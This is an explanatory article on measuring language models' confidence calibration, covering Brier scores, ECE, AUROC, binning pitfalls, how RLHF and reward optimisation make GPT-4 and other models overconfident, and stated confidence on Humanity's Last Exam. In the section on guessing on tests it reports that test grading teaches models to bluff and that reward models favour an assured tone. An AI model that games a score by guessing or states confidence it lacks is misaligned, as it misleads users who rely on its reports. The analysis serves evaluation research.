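*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows how to get the same parts by comparing the scores of three sets of reports. The first set is the original reports in the example, which have a Brier score of 0.234. The second set replaces each 95% with 75% and each 60% with 50%, the accuracy observed at each level, and scores 0.200. The reliability term is the difference between these two scores, 0.034. The third set replaces every report with the overall accuracy, 70%, and scores 0.210. The resolution is the difference between the second and third scores, 0.010.

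Adjusting reports to match a past record is called recalibration. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but can't improve resolution. A developer can relabel every 95% as 75%, but this won't reveal which 20 of the 80 answers are wrong. Recalibration may also help less than expected on new questions. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that a decomposition computed from a limited sample overstates how much recalibration could improve the score.

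Because the uncertainty term depends on accuracy, a model can have a low Brier score even when its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), LLaMA-3's ECE was worst in Chinese, at 0.42, but its Brier score there, 0.196, was the second best among the non-English languages. Most of its Chinese answers were wrong. A model that gave only wrong answers, each with 42% confidence, would have an ECE of 0.42 and a Brier score of 0.42², or about 0.18. A model that always reported 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would have an ECE of 0 but a worse Brier score, 0.21.

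### Telling right answers from wrong ones

AUROC measures discrimination, the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

The example has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 60 × 10 = 600 pairs, and the two tie in 60 × 20 + 10 × 10 = 1,300 pairs. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (600 + 650)/2,100, or about 0.595. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one.

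AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers a reader accepts against the share of wrong answers accepted, as the reader lowers the confidence required. If the reader accepts only answers given with 95% confidence, 86% of the right answers pass, but so do 67% of the wrong ones. If confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, the reader could accept most of the right answers while accepting few wrong ones.

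AUROC uses only the order of the reports. If the model's reports had been 20% and 10% instead of 95% and 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.595. AUROC therefore also works for ratings that are not probabilities. ECE can't be calculated for Peirce's marks from 0 to 3 in the pressure experiment, because a mark of 2 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate, but their AUROC is about 0.64.

Suppose another model gives the same 100 answers but reports 70% confidence in each. The table compares its reports with the original model's and with the recalibrated reports of 75% and 50%.

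| Reports | ECE | RMS error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 60% | 0.18 | 0.184 | 0.234 | 0.595 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| Recalibrated: 75% or 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.595 |

The constant report beats the original on calibration and on the Brier score, but it doesn't help a reader find the wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two more extreme cases, both involving a model that always reports 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all right.

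*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder version of this trade-off in real data. The models answered 28% of 842 questions correctly. Recalibrated verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than a signal based on consensus in the models' behaviour because it stayed near the overall accuracy, never exceeding 50% in nine of the ten settings compared. The consensus signal had twice the resolution and the best Brier score.

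All of these measures miss faults that appear only when one compares a model's confidence in related answers. If a question has one right answer, the probabilities of rival answers can't add up to more than 100%. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) drew 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from a Qwen reasoning model and asked for its confidence in each answer. They grouped answers with the same meaning, then added up the confidence in the different answers to each question. On average, the total differed from 100% by about 500 percentage points, because the model often claimed to be nearly certain of several incompatible answers.

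### What distorts the measures

The choice of bins can hide errors. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 92% confidence, all of them right, and 50 at 98%, of which 45 are right. It is 8 points underconfident in the first group and 8 points overconfident in the second. If one bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds both groups, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. Putting the groups in separate bins gives an ECE of 0.08. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, sampling noise aside, binning can lower the measured error but not raise it. Narrower bins allow less cancellation, but each holds fewer answers, which makes the estimate noisier.

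The number of bins affects some results more than others. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) of a model's original confidence scores rose from 0.133 with five bins to 0.156 with 20. Two recalibrated versions had lower errors, and the ranking of the three stayed the same as the number of bins changed. For LLaMA-3 in languages other than English, *Beyond the Final Layer* found almost the same error, about 0.23, with 10 to 25 bins.

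Papers that report the same measure may bin their answers differently. For RMS error, *AugMix* (2019), a study of image classifiers, put 100 answers in each bin. *AssertBench* (2025) used 50, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 proof tasks, used 40. Matta and colleagues instead divided the confidence scale into 20 equal ranges.

Small samples make good calibration look worse than it is, because the share of right answers varies by chance and ECE counts a gap in either direction as error. Suppose a model's answers at 60% confidence have a 60% chance of being right. In batches of 20, the share of right answers will differ from 60% by about 9 points on average, and about a quarter of batches will contain 10 right answers or fewer. Chance could therefore easily explain the example's gap at 60%, but not its gap at 95%, where a calibrated model would get about 76 of the 80 answers right and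 almost never as few as 60.

Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias in expected calibration error (ECE) by simulating models whose true calibration they knew. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, and putting an equal number of answers in each bin reduced it. They also proposed using the largest number of bins for which accuracy never falls as confidence rises. On ten image classifiers, this method identified the best recalibration technique seven times, compared with three for ordinary ECE. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) instead recommends subtracting an estimate of the bias.

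*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies the bin-choosing method to language models. The method assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption by how developers train classifiers, but that argument doesn't apply to a percentage that a language model writes as text.

Written percentages also cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. Most bins are nearly empty in such data, and a small change in their boundaries can move many answers into a different bin.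 For example, reports of 95% and 100% share a bin when there are ten equal bins, but not when there are 20.

Bins with equal numbers of answers have a different problem when reports are clustered, because they must split answers that have the same confidence. If a program sorts the 100 answers in the example by confidence and cuts the list in half, the lower half will contain all 20 answers at 60% and 30 of the 80 at 95%. The RMS error can range from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on which 30 they are. It will usually be near the low end if the tied answers are in random order, but it could be higher if the list runs from easy subjects to hard ones. Grouping answers by their exact reported confidence avoids the problem when there are only a few distinct values.

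Clustering also prevents readers from ranking answers that have the same confidence figure. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better when they asked for a number from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100.

Wrong answer keys can make a model look overconfident. If five of the 20 answers marked wrong at 95% confidence in the example were actually right, the ECE would fall from 0.18 to 0.13, and AUROC would rise from 0.595 to 0.633. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*. They approved 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and couldn't settle the remaining 689. The repairs raised the accuracy of eight models by 7 to 10 points on average. The researchers also found that errors in a question or its key were strongly associated with the models' confidence, so these errors probably don't affect all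 confidence levels equally. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, dropping the 37 of 1,065 items with disputed labels lowered the ECE only from 0.143 to 0.138.

Finally, measured calibration depends on which questions the test includes. A model that is overconfident about law and underconfident about geography could look perfectly calibrated on a test that mixes the two. Matta and colleagues show that selecting only the questions a model got wrong makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. In the example, average confidence in the 30 wrong answers is 83%, so a test made of those questions alone would give an ECE of 0.83. Discarding questions that models answer correctly, as *Humanity's Last Exam* did, also makes models look more overconfident.

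### Turning hedges into numbers

All these measures except AUROC require a probability, and AUROC requires at least a ranking of answers by confidence. Phrases such as "almost certainly" and "I think" don't provide a number, and how to rank them isn't always obvious. Researchers can assign each phrase a fixed value, but this ignores context, such as whether a hedge applies to the whole answer or only to one date.

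A judge, usually another language model, can consider context when rating how certain the wording sounds, as in Gani and colleagues' study of reasoning traces. Agreement with human readers supports the judge's ratings, but it doesn't show that the certainty expressed matches the chance of being right.

When a model expresses confidence in words, its ECE depends partly on the probabilities a judge assigns to those words. Suppose the model in the example had written "almost certainly" instead of 95% and "probably" instead of 60%. A judge that assigns these phrases 0.95 and 0.60 produces an ECE of 0.18. Another judge that assigns "almost certainly" 0.85 produces an ECE of 0.10 from the same text. AUROC is 0.595 with both judges because they rank the phrases in the same order.

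*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes whether a model has internal information about its uncertainty from whether it expresses that information accurately. Even when the model writes its confidence as a percentage, a poor score can't show which of the two failed. Using a judge adds a third possible source of error.

### How people do on the same measures

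Psychologists measured calibration in people long before language models existed. Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed this work in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1982). When people judged whether statements of general knowledge were true or false, they were overconfident at every level of confidence. They were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were 100% certain.

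In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (1977), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were most overconfident on hard questions. Their overconfidence shrank as questions became easier, and on very easy ones they tended to be underconfident. This pattern is called the hard–easy effect.

The effect can arise simply because confidence changes less than difficulty does. A person who always says 70% will be 20 points overconfident on a test where half the answers are right, and 20 points underconfident on a test where 90% are right. A comparison between people and models therefore needs to use the same questions and should account for accuracy, since a test that is hard for people may be easy for a model.

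### Which measure to use

Calibration measures are the right choice for judging whether a model's average stated confidence can be believed. In the example, the model's stated confidence averages 88%, so a reader would expect 88 right answers out of 100 but get 70. The signed gap shows the size and direction of this error, and ECE also picks up errors that would cancel out in the average.

AUROC is more useful to someone deciding which answers to check first. Checking the 20 answers given 60% confidence would uncover 10 mistakes, while checking 20 answers at random would uncover about 6. If the model gave every answer 70% confidence, the reader could only check at random. AUROC is only 0.595 in the example because 20 of the 30 mistakes are among the answers given 95% confidence.

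The reliability diagram shows how often answers at each confidence level are correct, which determines whether a particular answer needs checking. In the example, a quarter of the answers given at 95% confidence are wrong. Someone who can accept one mistake in 20 should therefore check all of them, even though the model's stated confidence suggests that none needs checking.

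## GPT-4 before and after training on human approval

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Newer models have long since replaced it, but OpenAI published unusually direct measurements of its confidence after pre-training and after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### The two calibration plots

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the results as two reliability diagrams, also called calibration plots. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with four options, A to D. The researchers measured GPT-4's confidence by the token probabilities of the four letters, not by asking it how sure it was, so a probability of 0.8 on "B" counted as 80% confidence in option B.

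Before post-training, the points lay close to the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. Afterwards, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. The plots cover all four options of each question, so these figures may not be comparable with an ECE based only on chosen answers.

Post-training did not make GPT-4 less knowledgeable. OpenAI gave both versions a set of exams, on which the pre-trained model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. RLHF also greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A model can therefore become more truthful while its probabilities become less accurate.

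GPT-4 was still better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on at least one test. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested both models on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right, compared with 55% of GPT-3.5's at a similar probability.

OpenAI's plots compare GPT-4 at the beginning and end of post-training, so they can't show which stage made calibration worse. They also use the probability the model assigned to a single answer letter, a number that someone chatting with GPT-4 would not have seen.

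### Asking a model about its own answers

Eight months before GPT-4's release, Anthropic researchers tested how well language models can evaluate their own answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied pre-trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions that displayed lettered options, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. A model can usually pick the best option by comparing it with the others, but to use "none of the above" it has to judge whether each one is correct.

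Open questions have no answer letters to compare, so the researchers used a measure called P(True). They had the model write an answer, then put the question and answer into a new prompt and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". Because the model judges one fixed answer, its probability isn't split between wordings such as "1961" and "in 1961".

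P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. Showing the model several of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as mathematical solutions and code.

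The models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere. Newer models have a similar problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites 2026 work in which models trained to follow instructions were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the model's estimate, made before it proposes any answer, of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and used the fraction that were right as the target for that question. If 20 were right, the target was two thirds. They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole model to predict these targets.

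On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic but only 0.606 for completing passages from stories. Calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor, and the models were mostly underconfident.

Two results suggest that P(IK) partly reflects what a particular model can do with the information it has, and not only how hard a question is for any model. When the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training data, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a useful hint.

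### Why predicting text favours calibration

During pre-training, the model receives a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Suppose a certain word follows a certain phrase 60% of the time. If the model gives that word a probability q, its expected penalty is:

L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

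The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6. The penalty, using natural logarithms, is 0.67 at q = 0.6 and 0.78 at q = 0.8, so training pushes an exaggerated probability back towards the true frequency.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends this reasoning to whole replies. If the replies a model gave high probabilities were less common in real text than those probabilities implied, scaling them all down would reduce the penalty. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore have made it by the end of training. The argument establishes agreement between the model's probabilities and real text at one probability threshold, a weaker property than a low ECE.

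The penalty measures how well the model's probabilities match text, and only indirectly how well they match the truth. If most writers repeat a misconception, a model that predicts text well will give it a high probability.

Even a perfectly calibrated model will produce false statements. If it has never seen a person's birthday, it should give each date a probability of about 1/365. Any date it then picks will almost certainly be wrong, even though the low probability was accurate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that good text predictors should make such errors even under ideal conditions.

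*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the number of facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many errors to expect from a pre-trained model. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses a method from the mathematician Alan Turing, based on the idea that when many items in a sample occur only once, many others probably haven't occurred at all.

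### Why rewards favour certainty

Training on reward lacks the term that holds probabilities to real frequencies. Suppose answer A is right for 60% of questions of some kind and answer B for the other 40%, and the model can't tell the questions apart. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model chooses A with probability q, its expected reward is:

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, so the best strategy is to always choose A. The token probability of A is then 100%, even though A is right only 60% of the time, because the probability now reflects which answer has the highest expected reward.

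Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. With a standard form of this penalty, the best odds for A are the starting odds multiplied by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts at 60%, d is 0.2, and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11, a probability of about 92%.

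In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a reward model, which is trained on people's choices to predict which replies they prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to replies with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality, and that models stated more exaggerated confidence after RLHF than before. A biased reward model therefore affects the words and numbers that users see, as well as the token probabilities behind them.

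### Which kind of training does the damage

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that training a model to imitate text tends to produce calibrated confidence, while optimizing a reward produces overconfidence. To test this, they further trained the small model Qwen3-4B with three methods on the same data: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers; GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning; and direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model.

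They measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the answer labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The table gives averages over seven tests.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
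| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT gave by far the best calibration, which shows that training by imitation can correct a model's confidence, at least on the kinds of task used in the training. But the claim in the paper's abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable is too strong. Both lowered the ECE, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. Qwen3-4B had also been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning harms the calibration of a model that was well calibrated to begin with.

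*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison for DPO. It tested three versions of Mistral-7B and counted answers with the same meaning as one answer. The pre-trained version and the version with only SFT were better calibrated than the version with SFT and DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

Calibration also varies in post-trained models. Xie and colleagues tested GLM-4-9B as its developers released it and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.016 to 0.086 on the four tests with fixed answer choices, and 0.137 to 0.315 on the three open-answer tests.

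If training on reward merely exaggerates differences between probabilities, reversing the exaggeration should restore calibration. Researchers can try this by changing the temperature T, a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is above 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

When Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model after RLHF, its calibration looked very poor, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it on three different tests. If four options have probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, this adjustment lowers the first to about 68% and raises the others to about 11% each, without changing their order.

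The adjustment worked less well in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), where it reduced the calibration error of a model trained with DPO only from 0.195 to 0.113. Further training designed for calibration reduced the error to 0.024. Training on calibration error alone brought the error close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instead uses the pre-trained model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing the parameters.

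Exaggerated probabilities make it harder to control a system with a confidence threshold. Xie and colleagues built a system that searched for documents only when Qwen3-4B's confidence in an answer fell below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to just 31%, because so few answers had confidence between those values. After SFT, the same change increased the share from under 2% to about 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the system searched.

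### Guessing on tests

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also blames the way researchers grade models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined used this kind of grading. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests may therefore be teaching them to bluff.

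The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If p is the probability that an answer is right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The penalty printed in the paper is 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. With a penalty of 3, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

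The penalty would change the best strategy for the model in the earlier example, which got 60 of 80 answers right at 95% confidence and 10 of 20 at 60%. When wrong answers score zero, the model gets 70 points by answering everything and 60 by abstaining on the 20 doubtful questions. When each wrong answer loses 3 points, it gets 70 − 90 = −20 by answering everything and 60 − 60 = 0 by abstaining on those 20.

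The penalty can't prevent errors that the model is confident about. This model is 95% confident in 20 of its 30 wrong answers, so it would still give them at a threshold of 0.9. Each would subtract 9 points, so the 60 correct answers and 20 errors would score 60 − 180 = −120. Such a test would expose the overconfidence, but the developer would still have to find a way to reduce it.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that the idea is not new. The paper itself acknowledges earlier work on penalties, and presents its contribution as stating the threshold in the instructions and adding it to established tests. A more serious objection is that the proof describes the best strategy for a test-taker but doesn't establish how much of a model's overconfidence comes from developers chasing test scores, and how much from other causes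 such as reward models that give higher scores to an assured tone.

The scheme also reduces confidence to a choice between answering and abstaining. When the threshold is 75%, a model should answer whether its confidence is 76% or 99%, and reporting the difference does not improve its score. The paper concedes that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedging and treats trivial and serious errors alike, but defends the scheme as a practical improvement on tests that give no credit for admitting doubt.

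### Asking for a number

If post-training distorts token probabilities, a user might do better by asking the model for its confidence. According to Meyer and colleagues' summary of *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), confidence obtained by asking could outperform token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. One possible reason is that the model writes its confidence as separate text, so it can still write "70%" even if training has pushed the probability of its chosen answer close to 100%.

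Meyer and colleagues cite Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) among the broader evaluations that soon found systematic overconfidence and large effects from the wording of the request. No single way of asking for confidence worked best in every setting.

Researchers often can't repeat Tian's comparison on the leading models of 2025 and 2026 because companies withhold the token probabilities. Meyer and colleagues could compare only methods that don't need them. They asked 99 trivia questions and had the models write their confidence alongside their answers. This written confidence had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash, and an ECE of 0.048 and an AUROC of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement between repeated answers did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5. The results for written confidence are good, but the evidence is limited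 because DeepSeek Flash gave only nine wrong answers and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight.

After a second request for the probability that its answer was correct, DeepSeek Flash's average confidence fell to 78%, although 91% of its answers were right. The second request slightly raised Claude Sonnet 5's AUROC but worsened its calibration.

The limits that Xiong and colleagues described still apply on less familiar tasks. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten answers about happiness to authors aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 got between 23% and 35% of the matches right, about what guessing would give, but reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right and reported only 67%. Five of the six models were no more accurate when they were more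 confident. Lee used only three texts and chose ones likely to mislead, so the results show that current models' confidence can be a very poor guide to correctness, but not how often it is.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found large calibration errors when models did the more ordinary work of rating qualities of texts. On humorously edited headlines, the written confidence of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.27, respectively. When the models rated how much a text conveys a feeling of being in control, the ECEs were 0.62 and 0.45.

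Recalibration reduced all four errors to about 0.03 or less, but the Brier scores on the headlines were still about 0.23. The uncertainty part of that score can't exceed 0.25, so the resolution was at most about 0.02. This means the corrected percentages did little to separate right ratings from wrong ones.

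## Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

GPT-4's calibration plots used exam questions that the model mostly answered correctly. Overconfidence does more harm on questions beyond a model's knowledge, where readers most need a warning. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of such questions, in January 2025. Models taking it must state their confidence in each answer as a number.

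### The questions and the prompt

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and researchers, wrote the exam's 2,500 questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. About 41% of the questions are on mathematics, and the rest cover subjects from chemistry to classical ballet. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the others require a short exact answer.

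Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model succeeded. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and that about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. The reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

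The benchmark prompts the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, then checks the answer against the key and extracts the confidence score. If the reply contains no score, o3-mini records 100%, so a model that omits scores will look more overconfident than it is.

A model's explanation doesn't count toward its score. The organizers encouraged contributors to change a question, for example by adding answer choices, if a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. This makes lucky correct answers rarer, but it's impossible to tell from the scores how many remain.

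### Accuracy and calibration error since 2025

The eight models in the exam's first results answered between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions correctly. Their root-mean-square (RMS) calibration errors, which measure the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, were all above 70%. The table compares three of these models with later entries on Scale's leaderboard, last updated September 17, 2026.

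| Model | Results from | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | Early 2025 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Early 2025 | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3 (high) | April 2025 | 20.3% | 34% |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51% |
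| Second-placed entry | September 2026 | 46.5% | 20% |
| Top entry | September 2026 | 54.8% | 39% |

In its own tests, the company Artificial Analysis found a similar top accuracy on *Humanity's Last Exam*, with 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5.

Accuracy has improved much more steadily than calibration. In August 2025 the top entry on the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had a calibration error of 50%, well above o3's 34%. More than a year later, 19 entries have higher accuracy than o3, but only one has a lower published calibration error. The second- and third-placed entries have almost the same accuracy but calibration errors of 20% and 51%.

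### Whether confidence fell or accuracy rose

A model that is overconfident on hard questions can reduce its calibration error by answering more of them correctly or by stating lower confidence. Readers need the model's average confidence to tell which happened. Han, Lee and colleagues at Scale (2025) published this figure for four OpenAI models in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* They also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems.

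| Model | Exam: accuracy | Exam: average confidence | Exam: RMS error | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: average confidence | GSM8K: RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 96.4% | 100% | 4% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 96.2% | 100% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 96.9% | 99% | 3% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 96.7% | 84% | 24% |

Between o1 and o3, accuracy on the exam rose by 12 points and average confidence fell by 38, so the improvement in calibration came mostly from lower confidence.

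For the 2026 models, the leaderboard's figures give only an upper limit on average confidence. RMS error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus error. This limit is approximate. The published figures for the four OpenAI models break the rule by up to about three points, presumably because of some difference in how Scale calculated them.

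The top entry's average confidence could be as high as 54.8 + 39, or about 94%. That is slightly above o1's, so higher accuracy alone could explain why its error is 44 points lower. The second-placed entry's average confidence can be at most about 67%, or 70% allowing for the discrepancy. Its error is 63 points lower than o1's but its accuracy is only 38.5 points higher, so it must also have stated much lower confidence. In the 2026 results, then, some models have lower error partly because they state less confidence, while others may state almost as much as o1 did and be right more often.

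Lower confidence isn't necessarily more informative. Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence scores with random numbers from 0 to 100. For o3, the random numbers had an error of 36%, not significantly different from the 34% for its own scores. For o1, the error fell from 83% to 45%. Random numbers average about 50%, which is too high for such a hard exam but much closer to o1's accuracy than o1's own 93%.

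Han and colleagues also plotted accuracy against confidence and saw no strong relation between the two for o3. Its confidence scores were spread almost evenly over the whole range, so their average was lower than o1's, but a reader could tell little from any one score about whether the answer was correct.

### The same models on easy questions

Although o3 was about 35 points overconfident on the exam, it was about 13 points underconfident on GSM8K, where it answered 96.7% of the problems correctly but reported average confidence of 84%. The other three models were slightly overconfident on GSM8K, and o1 and o3-mini reported 100% confidence for nearly every answer.

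This resembles the hard–easy effect in people. o3's accuracy was 76 points lower on the exam than on GSM8K, but its confidence was only 29 points lower. The drops in accuracy and confidence were 79 and 22 points for o4-mini, and 88 and 7 points for o1. All four models were less confident on the harder questions, though the difference was small for o1 and o3-mini. Han and colleagues concluded that the models were not completely uncalibrated.

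To find out why o3 sometimes gave low confidence scores, the researchers asked it to explain its score as well as its answer. o3 still didn't explain its scores, but on GSM8K the new prompt eliminated scores below 50%, raised average confidence to 90%, and reduced the calibration error from 24% to 9%. Accuracy barely changed.

The new prompt improved o3's calibration on GSM8K by making the model state higher confidence, which helps on a test where nearly every answer is right. The improvement can't have come from better answers. If the prompt had also raised o3's confidence on *Humanity's Last Exam*, it would have made calibration worse there, but Han and colleagues reported its effect only on GSM8K.

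### Questions that models had already failed

The exam's filter makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose such a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each and gets 800 right. If an exam keeps only the 200 questions the model got wrong, and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, it will score zero and have a calibration error of 80%.

The effect depends on the model repeating its mistakes. If each failure were pure chance, the model would get about 160 of the 200 questions right on a second attempt, and its 80% confidence would still be accurate. But the models used for filtering scored 2.7% to 8.0% when the researchers tested them on the finished exam, so they must have repeated most of their failures.

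These models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with o1-mini and o1-preview added for questions without images. The first four also appear in the exam's first results, with calibration errors of 83% to 89%. Those results include four other models that were not used in the filtering: Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Their errors were 73% to 87%. The filter could still have affected these four indirectly, because models trained on similar text probably share many misconceptions.

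The number of submissions suggests that filtering doesn't explain all of o1's overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated model that is 93% confident would fail about 4,900 of 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed the filter, and if the finished exam is typical of them, about three quarters were short-answer questions, which passed only if o1 failed them. That makes about 9,750 failures, roughly twice as many as a calibrated model would have. The estimate is rough because it assumes that o1 was as confident about all 13,000 questions as about the 2,500 in the exam.

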